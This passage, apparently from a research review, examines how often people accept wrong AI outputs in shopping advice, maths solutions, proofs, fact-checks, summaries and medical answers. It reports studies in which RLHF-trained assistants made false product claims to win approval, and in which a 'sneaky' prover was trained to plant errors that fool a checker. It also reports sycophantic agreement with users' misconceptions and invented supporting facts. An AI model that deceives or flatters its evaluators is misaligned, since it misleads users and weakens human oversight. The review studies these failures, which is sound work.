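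The researchers then let the simulated customer see the likely outcome of a purchase before rating the assistant, and satisfaction and value rose together. They also report that people did better with these models than with models trained by ordinary RLHF. Showing the outcome, like giving the story to a reward model, lets the rater see whether the advice was true.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the trained Llama-3-8B assistant made false claims. The researchers set up each scenario so that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or came with no information about it.

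| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed it was there, before RLHF | Claimed it was there, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |

In the middle row, which matters most for the dispute, the assistant had been told that the feature was missing and still claimed it was there in about two thirds of cases. False claims were more common when the assistant lacked this information, as one would expect from the critics' argument, but they didn't depend on it. The customers' lack of information was enough for false claims to be rewarded.

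These percentages come from a language model's classification of the assistant's claims, so they are not false acceptance rates. The study used human participants only to check how well an AI judge agreed with people in spotting empty or misleading language. The table shows that training on feedback can increase the number of false claims people would have to catch. It doesn't show what share they would catch, though a customer who sees only the price has little information for judging the claims.

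### Size and cause

No later study seems to have repeated the original comparison, in which people judged wrong answers from the same model before and after preference training. The critics' improved training would make such a study more expensive. Researchers would need roughly 200 wrong answers from each stage to measure a change to within about ten percentage points. A model that errs on 28% of questions would have to answer more than 700 to produce that many, compared with 250 in the original study, and matching the questions across the two stages would raise the number further.

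On present evidence, the most likely cause is a reward that doesn't penalize the errors in question. Using a perfect reward instead greatly reduced the rise, and showing the simulated shoppers the outcome of their purchases significantly narrowed the gap between satisfaction and value. RLHF can have this flaw because people often can't check what they are rating, but it doesn't have to. Other training methods can have it too, as in the programming experiment, where no person rated anything during training.

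For the story questions, the rises of about 24 points come from models that mostly lacked access to the evidence and were trained on rewards computed without it. The critics think these faults inflated the effect. They are probably right, because a model that can gain reward by being correct is under less training pressure to sound correct. Nobody has measured how much of the rise would remain if the model and its reward model both had the full story, and it could be most of it or none.

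The 18.3-point rise for programs is harder to explain away. If all of it came from problems with shortened descriptions, and these made up 30% of the wrong programs, the false acceptance rate on them would have had to rise by about 61 points (18.3/0.3), from roughly 30% to roughly 90%. These problems are probably harder, so they may make up more of the wrong programs, but even if they made up half, the rate on them would have had to rise by 37 points. The shortening could also have changed how the model wrote all of its programs, which this calculation can't rule out. The experiment's design raises larger doubts, since it used only ten evaluators and rewarded programs for passing two easy tests.

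## Maths solutions judged in 45 seconds

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI found in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* that people made more mistakes judging a model's school maths solutions after it was trained only to be right. They call a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any errors. Wen and colleagues' results with a perfect reward might suggest instead that a model trained this way would stay easy to check.

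### A reward for right answers only

The problems came from GSM8K, which OpenAI describes as a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems, each needing two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, a pink frog weighs 50 pounds, the weights of several other coloured animals are given relative to it, and the solver has to find the total weight of a container holding one of each.

Kirchner and colleagues started with a GPT-4-family model that they had lightly fine-tuned on maths text. They trained it with PPO, the algorithm Wen and colleagues used, and rewarded it whenever its final answer matched the known one, regardless of the working. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer because it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right.

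The researchers then showed contractors solutions from before this training, after 3,000 steps of it and after 7,000 steps. Contractors had a strict 45 seconds to mark each solution as true or false. They could reliably tell right from wrong in the starting model's solutions, but were noticeably slower and less accurate on the trained model's. Kirchner and colleagues show the accuracies only in charts, but OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports nearly twice as many errors after training. Guessing gives a 50% error rate, so unless contractors did worse than guessing on the trained model's solutions, their error rate on the starting model's was at most about 26%.

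The main human study collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors. The researchers paid them for completing the work rather than for accuracy, and never told them whether a verdict was correct. They capped each person's work at four hours to limit fatigue, and dropped four people who did no better than chance.

Contractors could not use scratch paper, a calculator, a chatbot or the web. An ordinary reader gets through about 190 words in 45 seconds, but the frog problem and its solution come to about 240 words, plus a long chain of sums. Someone good at mental arithmetic could skip the solution, add up the weights (60 + 30 + 50 + 50 + 50 + 20 = 260) and compare the total with the model's answer. This gets harder as problems take more steps.

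Nobody rated solutions during this training, and no reward model or rule replaced a human checker, so the model was not rewarded for convincing people. A simpler explanation is that its style drifted, because the reward did not depend on clarity and training could change the style in any direction that led to right answers. Fixing a flawed reward, as the critics of Wen and colleagues recommend, removes the incentive to sound convincing but does not stop this drift. A developer could stop training while the solutions are still readable, but Kirchner and colleagues know of no principled way to choose when to stop.

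Accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, which are the ones where people most need to check. Some of the drop may come from how the researchers chose the problems. They used only problems for which a model had produced both right and wrong solutions, which excluded about a third of the problems in each round of their second experiment. The problems left for people to judge are probably harder when the model is stronger.

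### From accuracy to false acceptance

Kirchner and colleagues report accuracy, which is 100% minus the evaluation error rate, e. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so e is the average of the false acceptance rate F and the share of right solutions rejected, M:

e = (F + M)/2, and therefore F = 2e − M

Without M, we know only that F lies between zero and 2e. If the error rate rose from 15% to 28% (invented numbers), the false acceptance rate could have been anything up to 30% before training and up to 56% afterwards. It could even have fallen, if people had rejected many more correct solutions because they couldn't follow the working.

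The gold label makes this more likely. Kirchner and colleagues count a solution as correct if its final answer is right, but they asked contractors to judge whether the whole solution was valid. A contractor who rejected an incoherent solution with the right final answer would apparently have counted as mistaken, despite following the instructions. The experiment is good evidence that training for correctness can make solutions harder to judge, but it doesn't show that people accepted more wrong solutions.

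### Training against a weak checker

To keep solutions legible, the researchers trained the strong model, which they call the prover, against a much smaller model called the verifier. The verifier stands in for a human checker. It also comes from the GPT-4 family, but its initial training used about a thousandth of the computing power. Training runs in rounds:

1. The researchers train the verifier on right and wrong solutions to the same problems, so that it learns to give the right ones higher scores.
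2. They prompt the prover to play one of two roles, chosen at random. In the "helpful" role it should explain the problem correctly. In the "sneaky" role it should slip in a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
3. They train the prover with reinforcement learning, using the verifier's scores and the known answers.
4. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data. Both models then start again from their original state, so only the data carry over to the next round.

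The reward in step 3 depends on the role. The researchers first subtract the batch's average score from each solution's score, so a positive result means the solution was more convincing than average.

| Role | Convincing and right | Convincing and wrong | Less convincing than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Gains the score | Loses the score | −1 |
| Sneaky | Loses the score | Gains the score | −1 |

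A trick that fools the verifier in one round is included in the verifier's training data for the next, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones. Kirchner and colleagues found that the prover needed more and more training steps to do this as the rounds went on.

Some early tricks would not fool a person. One problem asks how many of 120 glasses of lemonade are left after Alex sells 60% of them (the answer is 48). A first-round solution that scored well with the verifier speculates about the families of women who sell lemonade and never calculates how many glasses are left.

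By the third round the errors were smaller. In one problem, Tom and Jerry paint 1,150 square feet with paint that costs $50 a gallon, and each gallon covers 400 square feet. The sneaky solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. It then rounds up to four gallons instead of three, so each of them pays $100 instead of $75. The other steps are correct, so an evaluator has to redo the division to find the error.

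OpenAI's summary gives another example, in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the sneaky solution multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36, which anyone who knows their times tables would catch. In the third round, it multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three to get 15 for Shawna, then multiplies that by five to get 75 for her father. Both multiplications are correct, so a reader has to check the question to find the mistake.

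When the verifier was a ten-thousandth the size of the prover, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the prover solved problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to read. The researchers can't rule out poor settings as the cause in either case.

### What happened to the human judges

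Contractors became more accurate and faster at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they had judged the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved substantially more problems.

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. OpenAI puts the helpful prover's gain at half of the other model's. The researchers think they may have overstated the loss, because they used one text as both the model's reasoning and its explanation to the reader. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training another to rewrite the result. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) develops this idea with a "translator" model that turns a fixed solver's solutions into a checkable form.

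By contrast, contractors' accuracy in judging the sneaky prover's solutions started comparatively high but fell over the rounds. If every sneaky solution they saw was wrong, as intended, the false acceptance rate is 100% minus this accuracy, so it must have risen.

The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. Only ten contractors took part, and they had one minute per solution instead of 45 seconds. They judged the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. Fatigue could explain the decline, but practice can't, because it should have made people better at catching errors.

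Kirchner and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate small portions of each sneaky solution. The worst portion stayed clearly invalid from round to round while the average rating rose, which suggests that the errors became subtler and were confined to fewer places in otherwise sound text.

In the same pilot, the researchers also rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier whether or not the solution was correct, which resembles RLHF with a reward model that developers keep retraining. People's accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds.

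### Newer studies of school maths

The best recent figures for school maths come from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the one behind the *Nature* study. The researchers used GSM8K solutions to which others had added nine kinds of error, such as a wrong operator, a missing step or an incorrect unit conversion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet converted the solutions into different formats, and each of 125 participants judged ten solutions in one format. Participants had to identify the faulty step in any solution they called wrong.

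Of the 500 solutions in the set, 450 were wrong. If participants saw them in that proportion, accuracy A equals 0.9(1 − F) + 0.1H, where H is the share of correct solutions they approved. The last column gives the lowest and highest F that fit each accuracy if H can be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

| Format | Accuracy | Average time | Implied false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds | 18% to 29% |
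| Text shown one step at a time, with coloured highlights | 80.6% | About 60 seconds | 10% to 22% |
| Lines of simplified code | 82.5% | About 60 seconds | 8% to 19% |
| Diagram linking the quantities | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds | 5% to 16% |

If the accuracy figure also required participants to find the faulty step, the last column overstates how many wrong solutions they accepted. But because 90% of the solutions are wrong, a format can raise accuracy just by making people more suspicious. Someone who called every solution wrong would score 90% on the verdicts alone, higher than any of the four groups.

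Highlights had a different effect in *HoT* (2025), where 63 students judged AI answers to maths and reading questions, with or without colours linking the reasoning to facts in the question. With highlights, students took nearly 25% less time and accepted 84.48% of the right answers, compared with 78.82% for plain text. But they recognised only 54.83% of the wrong answers, fewer than with plain text, and wrongly accepted about 45%. That gives a d′ (discrimination) of about 1.1 and a c (leniency) of about −0.4. The highlights seem to have made students more lenient, since they accepted more of both kinds of answer. The results cover 240 judgements, so the 45% is probably based on about 60 of them, with a margin of error of about 13 points.

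Colour therefore doesn't reliably help people catch errors, and the formats people like best may not either. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 participants judged GPT-5's reasoning on maths, factual and logic problems, presented in six formats. Some solutions contained one planted error, either a miscalculation or a false premise. Participants preferred solutions that began with a plan or split the problem into smaller questions, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong, and they reported high trust but little willingness to check.

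### Proofs

A proof has no final number to compare with a known answer, so people who can judge the argument must supply the reference label. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human graders judged 90.4% of AI-written proofs correctly, with a margin of 2.6 points. GPT-5, the best of the AI graders on a single attempt, scored 89.3%, a gap too small to show which was more accurate. According to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), the corpus contains over 5,000 proofs, of which human evaluators judged 43% correct.

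These figures give an upper limit on false acceptance. If 57% of the proofs behind the 90.4% figure were wrong, and graders erred only by accepting wrong proofs, they accepted 9.6/57, or about 17%, of the wrong proofs. The true rate is lower if some of the errors were rejections of good proofs. But since people supplied the labels, the 90.4% probably measures agreement between graders, and would not reflect a flaw that all of them overlooked.

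People did much better than AI graders in one case from *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs. The task was to prove a false statement in abstract algebra. Some models "proved" it by wrongly claiming that polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, in which every ideal can be generated by one element. The ideal generated by x and y is a counterexample, because it needs both generators. Human evaluators gave these proofs 0, while nearly every AI judge gave 0.9 or 1.0. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often people accept wrong proofs.

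*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) compares AI graders of research-level proofs against human verdicts. Under its grading procedure, one model accepted up to 2.5 times fewer wrong proofs, but it also rejected more good ones and agreed with people no more often overall. The procedure seems mostly to have made the model stricter rather than better at telling good proofs from wrong ones.

For research-level maths, nobody has a better verdict against which to check the graders' own. In June 2026, Nature reported on First Proof, a test in which anonymous specialists assessed four AI systems' answers to ten research-level problems. They graded each answer as flawless, publishable after minor revisions, publishable after major revisions, or rejected. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, an answer could be graded as needing minor revisions because of mathematical errors or inadequate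 citations. Measuring how often the specialists accepted wrong answers would require a rule for which grades count as acceptance and a later check that finds errors they missed, such as a formal proof that a computer can verify.

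## Long factual answers and summaries

A mistake in a school maths solution usually leads to a wrong final answer, so an evaluator can judge the solution as a whole. A biography or a summary of a news article can contain one error among twenty true statements, so whether someone who approves it has accepted a wrong answer depends on what researchers count as wrong.

### One text, many claims

Even an accurate model makes mistakes in long texts. If a model gets each claim right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a text with 20 claims has no errors only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% accuracy per claim, this rises to 82%.

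Researchers measure how evaluators deal with these errors in three main ways:

- Flaws found: the share of the known errors in a text that evaluators point out.
- Claims mislabelled: evaluators give a verdict on one claim at a time, and researchers count the wrong verdicts.
- Whole texts approved: evaluators give one verdict on the entire text, and researchers count approvals of texts that contain an error.

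The same evaluator can score very differently on these measures. Suppose a reader notices any given wrong claim 40% of the time and never objects to a correct one. The reader's miss rate is 60% when counted by flaws or claims, but when counted by whole texts it depends on how many errors each text contains.

| Wrong claims in the text | Chance that the reader approves it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 36% |
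| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 8% |

A better model can therefore look more misleading. If an older model makes three errors per text and a newer one makes only one, this reader approves 22% of the older model's texts and 60% of the newer model's, despite being equally good at spotting each error. Comparing models only on questions that both got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, would not fix this, because both texts would count as wrong.

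False alarms have the opposite effect and lower the rate. If the reader also objects to 3% of correct claims, they reject 46% of the 20-claim texts that contain no errors. They approve only 34% of the texts with one error, instead of 60%, because they often reject the text over a true claim. Counting whole texts records each of those rejections as a caught error.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one claim. "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and it has more than 13 moons" could be one claim or two. A summary can mislead by leaving something out, which gives researchers no false claim to count.

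### Fact-checking with ChatGPT's help

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) counted mislabelled claims. It used 200 claims, half true and half false, from a collection that people had written using Wikipedia to fool other people. Checking each claim required at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

The researchers recruited 80 people on Prolific and divided them into five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims as true or false, with no time limit. One group saw only the claims. The others also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search system, a short explanation by ChatGPT, both, or two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

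ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) worked from the same ten paragraphs. The verdicts in its single explanations were right for 78% of the claims, compared with 59.5% when it didn't have the paragraphs.

Each claim is either true or false, so anyone who misjudged a claim that ChatGPT also misjudged gave the same answer as ChatGPT. The false acceptance rate is therefore 100% minus people's accuracy on those claims. The table also includes the groups that never saw ChatGPT's verdict, to show how often people reached the same conclusion without it.

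| What people saw with the claim | Same verdict as ChatGPT when it was right | Same verdict as ChatGPT when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 51% |
| Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 46% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 65% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 57% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 44% |

People who read ChatGPT's explanation accepted 65% of its wrong verdicts, while people without any help gave the same wrong verdicts 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The explanation therefore added about 14 points. That increase is uncertain because each group made only about 70 judgements on these claims, so each rate has a margin of error of about 12 points. Si and colleagues nevertheless report the increase as statistically significant.

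People also worked faster with the explanation, taking about a minute per claim compared with about two and a half minutes with the paragraphs. The two groups were about equally accurate overall (74% and 73%). The paragraphs were safer when ChatGPT was wrong, but people with the paragraphs alone did worse when it was right. A company that measured only speed and overall accuracy would miss this difference and choose the explanation.

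The figures for people who read one explanation give a d′ (discrimination) of about 0.7 and a c (leniency) of about −0.8. For people who read arguments for both sides, d′ is almost the same, but c is about −0.2. Seeing both sides hardly changed how well people told ChatGPT's right answers from its wrong ones. It mainly reduced their lean towards ChatGPT's verdict, probably because they no longer knew which side ChatGPT favoured. As a result, their accuracy fell 14 points on the claims that ChatGPT had got right.

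Both arguments could sound convincing because ChatGPT invented facts to support the wrong one. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre, a former New York Yankees manager, ranks third in wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT correctly stated that he ranks fifth when arguing against the claim, but simply stated that he ranks third when arguing for it, which misled some participants.

Participants also wrote down why they made each decision. When they correctly rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself (40.7% of cases). For example, one true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

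A model that contradicted itself less often would give people fewer clues that an answer was wrong. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, arguments about stories became more consistent after RLHF, and people accepted more of the wrong ones. If the same happened with explanations of facts, people could accept more than 65% of a newer model's errors, even though it would make fewer of them.

People who accepted wrong explanations often said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they knew nothing about the subject. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Knowing something about the subject could also mislead people. One person rejected a correct explanation about a music room at Alcatraz because they thought they remembered it from a tour of the prison.

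### Choosing between a falsehood and its correction

People who supply preferences for RLHF also compare two texts, but they usually pick the better one, which may not be the true one. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) measured how often people choose the false text in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Sycophancy here means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief.

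The researchers, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, collected 266 misconceptions, including the beliefs that diamonds form from coal and that bulls hate the colour red. In each test, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. One reply politely corrects the user and explains why the belief is wrong, while the other agrees and argues for the belief as convincingly as possible.

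The researchers produced the second kind of reply by telling a language model to deceive people subtly. The model wrote 4,096 versions, and they kept the one that a reward model scored highest. This is much stronger selection than Khan and colleagues used for arguments about stories, where they chose from 16 versions. Five people then compared each pair of replies without being able to look anything up, for a total of 1,330 comparisons.

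People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues show the rates only in a chart and say that people chose false replies a "non-negligible" share of the time. The 95% and 45% figures in their text apply to the reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, not to people.

That reward model scored the convincing falsehood above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right," 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the falsehood, but the falsehood still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The reward model was trained on other data as well as human preferences for helpfulness, so its scores can't stand in for the choices of the people in the experiment.

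The researchers asked only which reply was better, so choosing the false one doesn't necessarily mean a person accepted it. Someone could have preferred it because it was well written, and someone who believed neither reply still had to choose one. This distinction doesn't matter for RLHF, because the reward model is trained on the choices and not the reasons for them.

The gold labels are also doubtful for some items. The hardest group includes the statements that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking and that the Weight Watchers programme is sensible and long-standing, which are matters of evidence or opinion. The researchers warn that some of their misconceptions may be true. They used web searches and GPT-4 to check the misconceptions that GPT-4 had written, and they recommend a larger, more thoroughly checked dataset.

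Sharma and colleagues ranked the misconceptions from easy to hard by the probability that Claude 2 gave to each being true, and that probability was below 1% for 76% of them. If the eight difficulty levels are about the same size, the lowest six contain mostly statements that Claude 2 confidently rejected. People still did worse on the higher levels, so the ranking seems to reflect what they find difficult.

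The researchers also looked for sycophancy in real training data. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset for 23 features, such as truthfulness. A statistical model then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. But no single feature changed a reply's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies.

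Training on these preferences had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when this stage began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed too. Similarly, RLHF was only part of the reason that tuned models answer questions raw models avoid.

In the misconceptions experiment, the people comparing the replies did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, which the researchers expected to make their choices more reliable. The rate could be higher for real users, because someone who already believes that sugar makes children hyperactive has a reason to approve a reply that agrees. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed later work and concluded that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive it.

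### Confident wording and missed errors

A text can also sound right because of its tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of AI-written texts and counted the texts in which people reported at least one error. Five models from 2023, including Meta's Llama 2 13B, wrote product descriptions, answers to "how to" questions and summaries of news articles.

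The researchers gave the models hidden instructions about style, such as to answer cautiously and uncertainly, as if they did not know the subject, or to be authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers from Prolific then marked whether each text contained various kinds of error, including factual errors. The researchers checked 300 of the texts themselves, about 60 in each of five styles, and used their own verdicts as the gold label.

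The table gives the share of texts marked as containing a factual error, leaving out texts in which the model refused to answer.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Share of faulty texts that crowdworkers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | At least 43% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% | At least 79% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | At least 91% |

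The last column is an estimate. For assertive texts, if every text that the crowdworkers marked contained an error, they caught 2.2 out of every 24.6 faulty texts, or 9%, and missed 91%. If some of their reports were false alarms, they missed more. The estimate also assumes that the texts the researchers checked contained errors about as often as the rest.

The 24.6% for assertive texts comes from about 14 faulty texts, so the true share of assertive texts with errors could be as low as about 13%. Crowdworkers would still have missed at least 83% of the faulty ones. The 12.5% for cautious texts comes from only about six faulty texts, so the true share of misses in cautious texts could be close to zero or well above 43%.

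Crowdworkers marked factual errors in about three times as many cautious texts as assertive ones, a difference that does not depend on the researchers' small sample. The researchers, however, found fewer errors in the cautious texts. Hosking and colleagues suggest this is because those texts were shorter and made fewer factual claims.

Crowdworkers also missed errors where a text misrepresented the material the model had been given, such as when a summary changed a fact from the article. They marked these errors in 2.6% of assertive texts, while the researchers found them in 19.3%, so crowdworkers missed at least 87% of cases. By the same calculation, they missed at least 67% in texts with no style instruction and at least 42% in cautious ones. People could catch these errors just by comparing the text with the article in front of them, but they did little better than on errors that required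 outside knowledge.

The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay suggests they had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of texts, and Hosking and colleagues report that the median pay in all their experiments was above £13 an hour. At that rate, a typical crowdworker spent less than 2.8 minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read the prompt, which might be a whole news article, and both texts, then check each text for several kinds of error and rate its quality.

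Combining verdicts may also have raised the number of missed errors. In a similar experiment on the same kinds of text, four crowdworkers checked each text and the researchers took the most common verdict. An error that only one of the four noticed would not count as caught. If each person caught 30% of faulty texts, a majority vote with ties split evenly would catch only about 22%.

Crowdworkers' overall impression of a text also affected how they judged its facts. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them a text that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in these texts, even though the instructions said the mismatch should not affect whether the facts were true. They also agreed with each other less about factual errors than about any other kind of error (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for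 whether the model had refused to answer).

Technical language had less effect than confidence. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 5.1% of texts in simple language and 4.4% of those in technical language. The researchers found errors in 25.0% of the simple texts and 18.6% of the technical ones, so crowdworkers missed at least three quarters of the faulty texts of each kind.

A separate group of crowdworkers gave more assertive texts higher scores for overall quality (correlation 0.68). This doesn't show that confidence caused the higher scores, since better answers may also sound more confident. But Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues present this as preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. If so, the results in the table suggest that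 RLHF could raise the false acceptance rate without making the model's reasoning more persuasive.

### Summaries with a planted flaw

More time does not guarantee that people find the errors in a summary. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI counted the flaws readers found. They set no time limit and told readers to take long enough to find every possible criticism at least 90% of the time.

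The readers checked summaries that covered one aspect of a longer text, such as the setting of a story. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, about 7 to 12 minutes of reading for an ordinary reader. For each question, a language model wrote one summary and a person tried to write a good one. The same person also wrote a second summary with a deliberately hard-to-detect flaw, and described the flaw for the researchers.

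Unaided readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time. A second group, who could also see eight criticisms written by a language model, found it 45% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, which gives 95% intervals of about 17% to 37% and 35% to 55%. The author of each flaw judged whether a reader's criticism had identified it.

Unaided readers missed 73% of the flaws. As with the bugs planted in ChatGPT's code, this is not a false acceptance rate, because readers who missed a flaw might have objected to something else in the summary. The readers were asked to find criticisms, not to approve or reject the summary. This probably made them more suspicious than ordinary users, who read a summary to learn what is in the text.

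The readers had no time limit, but they were told to read only as much of the text as they needed. That may have hidden some of the flaws, because a reader who checks each statement in a summary against the matching part of the text won't notice if the summary leaves out an important fact from elsewhere.

Unaided readers found nothing to criticise in 46% of the summaries written by the model, compared with 22% for readers who saw the model's criticisms. Readers who saw the criticisms also gave a lower average rating, 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. If the 78% of summaries criticised with help were exactly the flawed ones, unaided readers accepted 24 of every 78 flawed summaries, or about 31%. This is a rough estimate, because readers with help could also miss flaws or accept invalid criticisms. For the deliberately misleading summaries, the people who wrote the flaws judged 71% of the criticisms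 from readers with help to be valid, and 73% of those from readers without help.

Whether the 31% counts as accepting wrong answers depends on how a flaw is defined. Most of the model's criticisms were about missing information. For example, one summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the model criticized it for not mentioning that the story takes place in the video game Minecraft. The summary was incomplete, but someone who approved it would not have accepted an obviously false statement. The model's criticisms also helped readers find more serious errors, but most of the extra errors they found were minor.

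Saunders and colleagues also compared summaries from models of different ability. Readers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries, but in more than 30% of the best models'. Some of this difference is real improvement. The rest may be due to errors that were harder to see, since even among the summaries that readers did criticise, other models had more trouble criticising those from stronger models.

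### Medical answers judged by the public

Readers may lack the knowledge to judge even a short answer to a medical question. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients' questions. They then counted how many whole answers members of the public judged to be valid.

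Four doctors judged whether each AI answer was accurate by choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers scored these ratings as 3, 2 and 1 points and counted an answer as accurate if its total was at least 10 out of 12. By this rule, 44% of the answers had low accuracy.

In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions and an answer to each one, without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written the answer. They imagined being the patient who had asked each question, and they said whether the answer was valid.

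| Who wrote the answer | Share judged valid | Average rating for how easy it was to understand (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.58 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.48 |
| A doctor | 81% | 3.97 |

Guessing would give 50%. If low-accuracy answers count as wrong, the false acceptance rate is 87%, based on about 320 judgements. People accepted 95% of the accurate answers, which gives a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of about −1.4. They could barely tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones and approved nearly everything, so they were much more lenient than the people who read ChatGPT's explanations in the study by Si and colleagues.

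Not every low-accuracy answer is wrong. An answer rated "yes" by one doctor and "maybe" by three scores 9 points, so it counts as low accuracy although no doctor called it wrong. If half of the low-accuracy answers were acceptable and people judged 95% of those valid, they would have accepted 79% of the wrong answers (0.87 = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.79), which is still far above chance.

The participants also answered a different question from the doctors. Someone might call an answer valid because it sounds reasonable or suggests seeing a doctor, even if they are unsure the medical facts are right. The participants weren't directly affected by the advice either and, as the researchers point out, lacked a real patient's knowledge of the condition.

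The answers were short, and the inaccurate ones averaged about 40 words, so these readers did not miss errors for lack of reading time. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might improve it but that this was not guaranteed. The doctor said no. The trapped air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by draining the air through a tube, and lung reduction surgery treats a different condition. A reader who doesn't know this has no reason to doubt GPT-3's reply, and its caution may even make it sound responsible.

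The doctors' answers were often harder to follow. One about taping fingers for American football contains several typos and an unclosed bracket, while GPT-3's answer to the same question is in plain, correct English. This may be why people judged the doctors' answers valid less often than the inaccurate AI answers, though the difference was not statistically significant.

People were also about as willing to follow inaccurate advice as accurate advice, with average ratings of 3.85 and 4.00 out of 5. In another experiment, the researchers told people that all the answers came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor with AI help. The "doctor" label made people trust the accurate AI answers more but did not change their trust in the inaccurate ones. Shekar and colleagues did not test newer models, but they expect their findings to apply because those models still produce false information.

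### Expert readers

Doctors' ratings of AI text depend partly on who they believe wrote it. The four doctors who rated GPT-3's answers knew that an AI had written them. Three of them also rated answers from HealthTap's doctors, and they scored the AI answers significantly lower for accuracy than the HealthTap answers. Six other doctors rated both sets without knowing who wrote them and found no significant difference in accuracy.

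Either the first group was too harsh on the AI answers or the second group missed errors that the first had caught. Shekar and colleagues favour the first explanation, which they call a bias against AI. If they are right, some of the answers behind the 87% figure were better than they were labelled, and the public's false acceptance rate was lower. If the second group missed errors, doctors also accept faulty medical text more readily when they don't know that an AI wrote it. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it had no verdict more reliable than the doctors' own.

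Some hospitals have begun using language models to draft replies to patients' messages, relying on clinicians to catch errors before sending them. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, 35 studies of such drafts appeared between 2023 and 2025. In the real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used.

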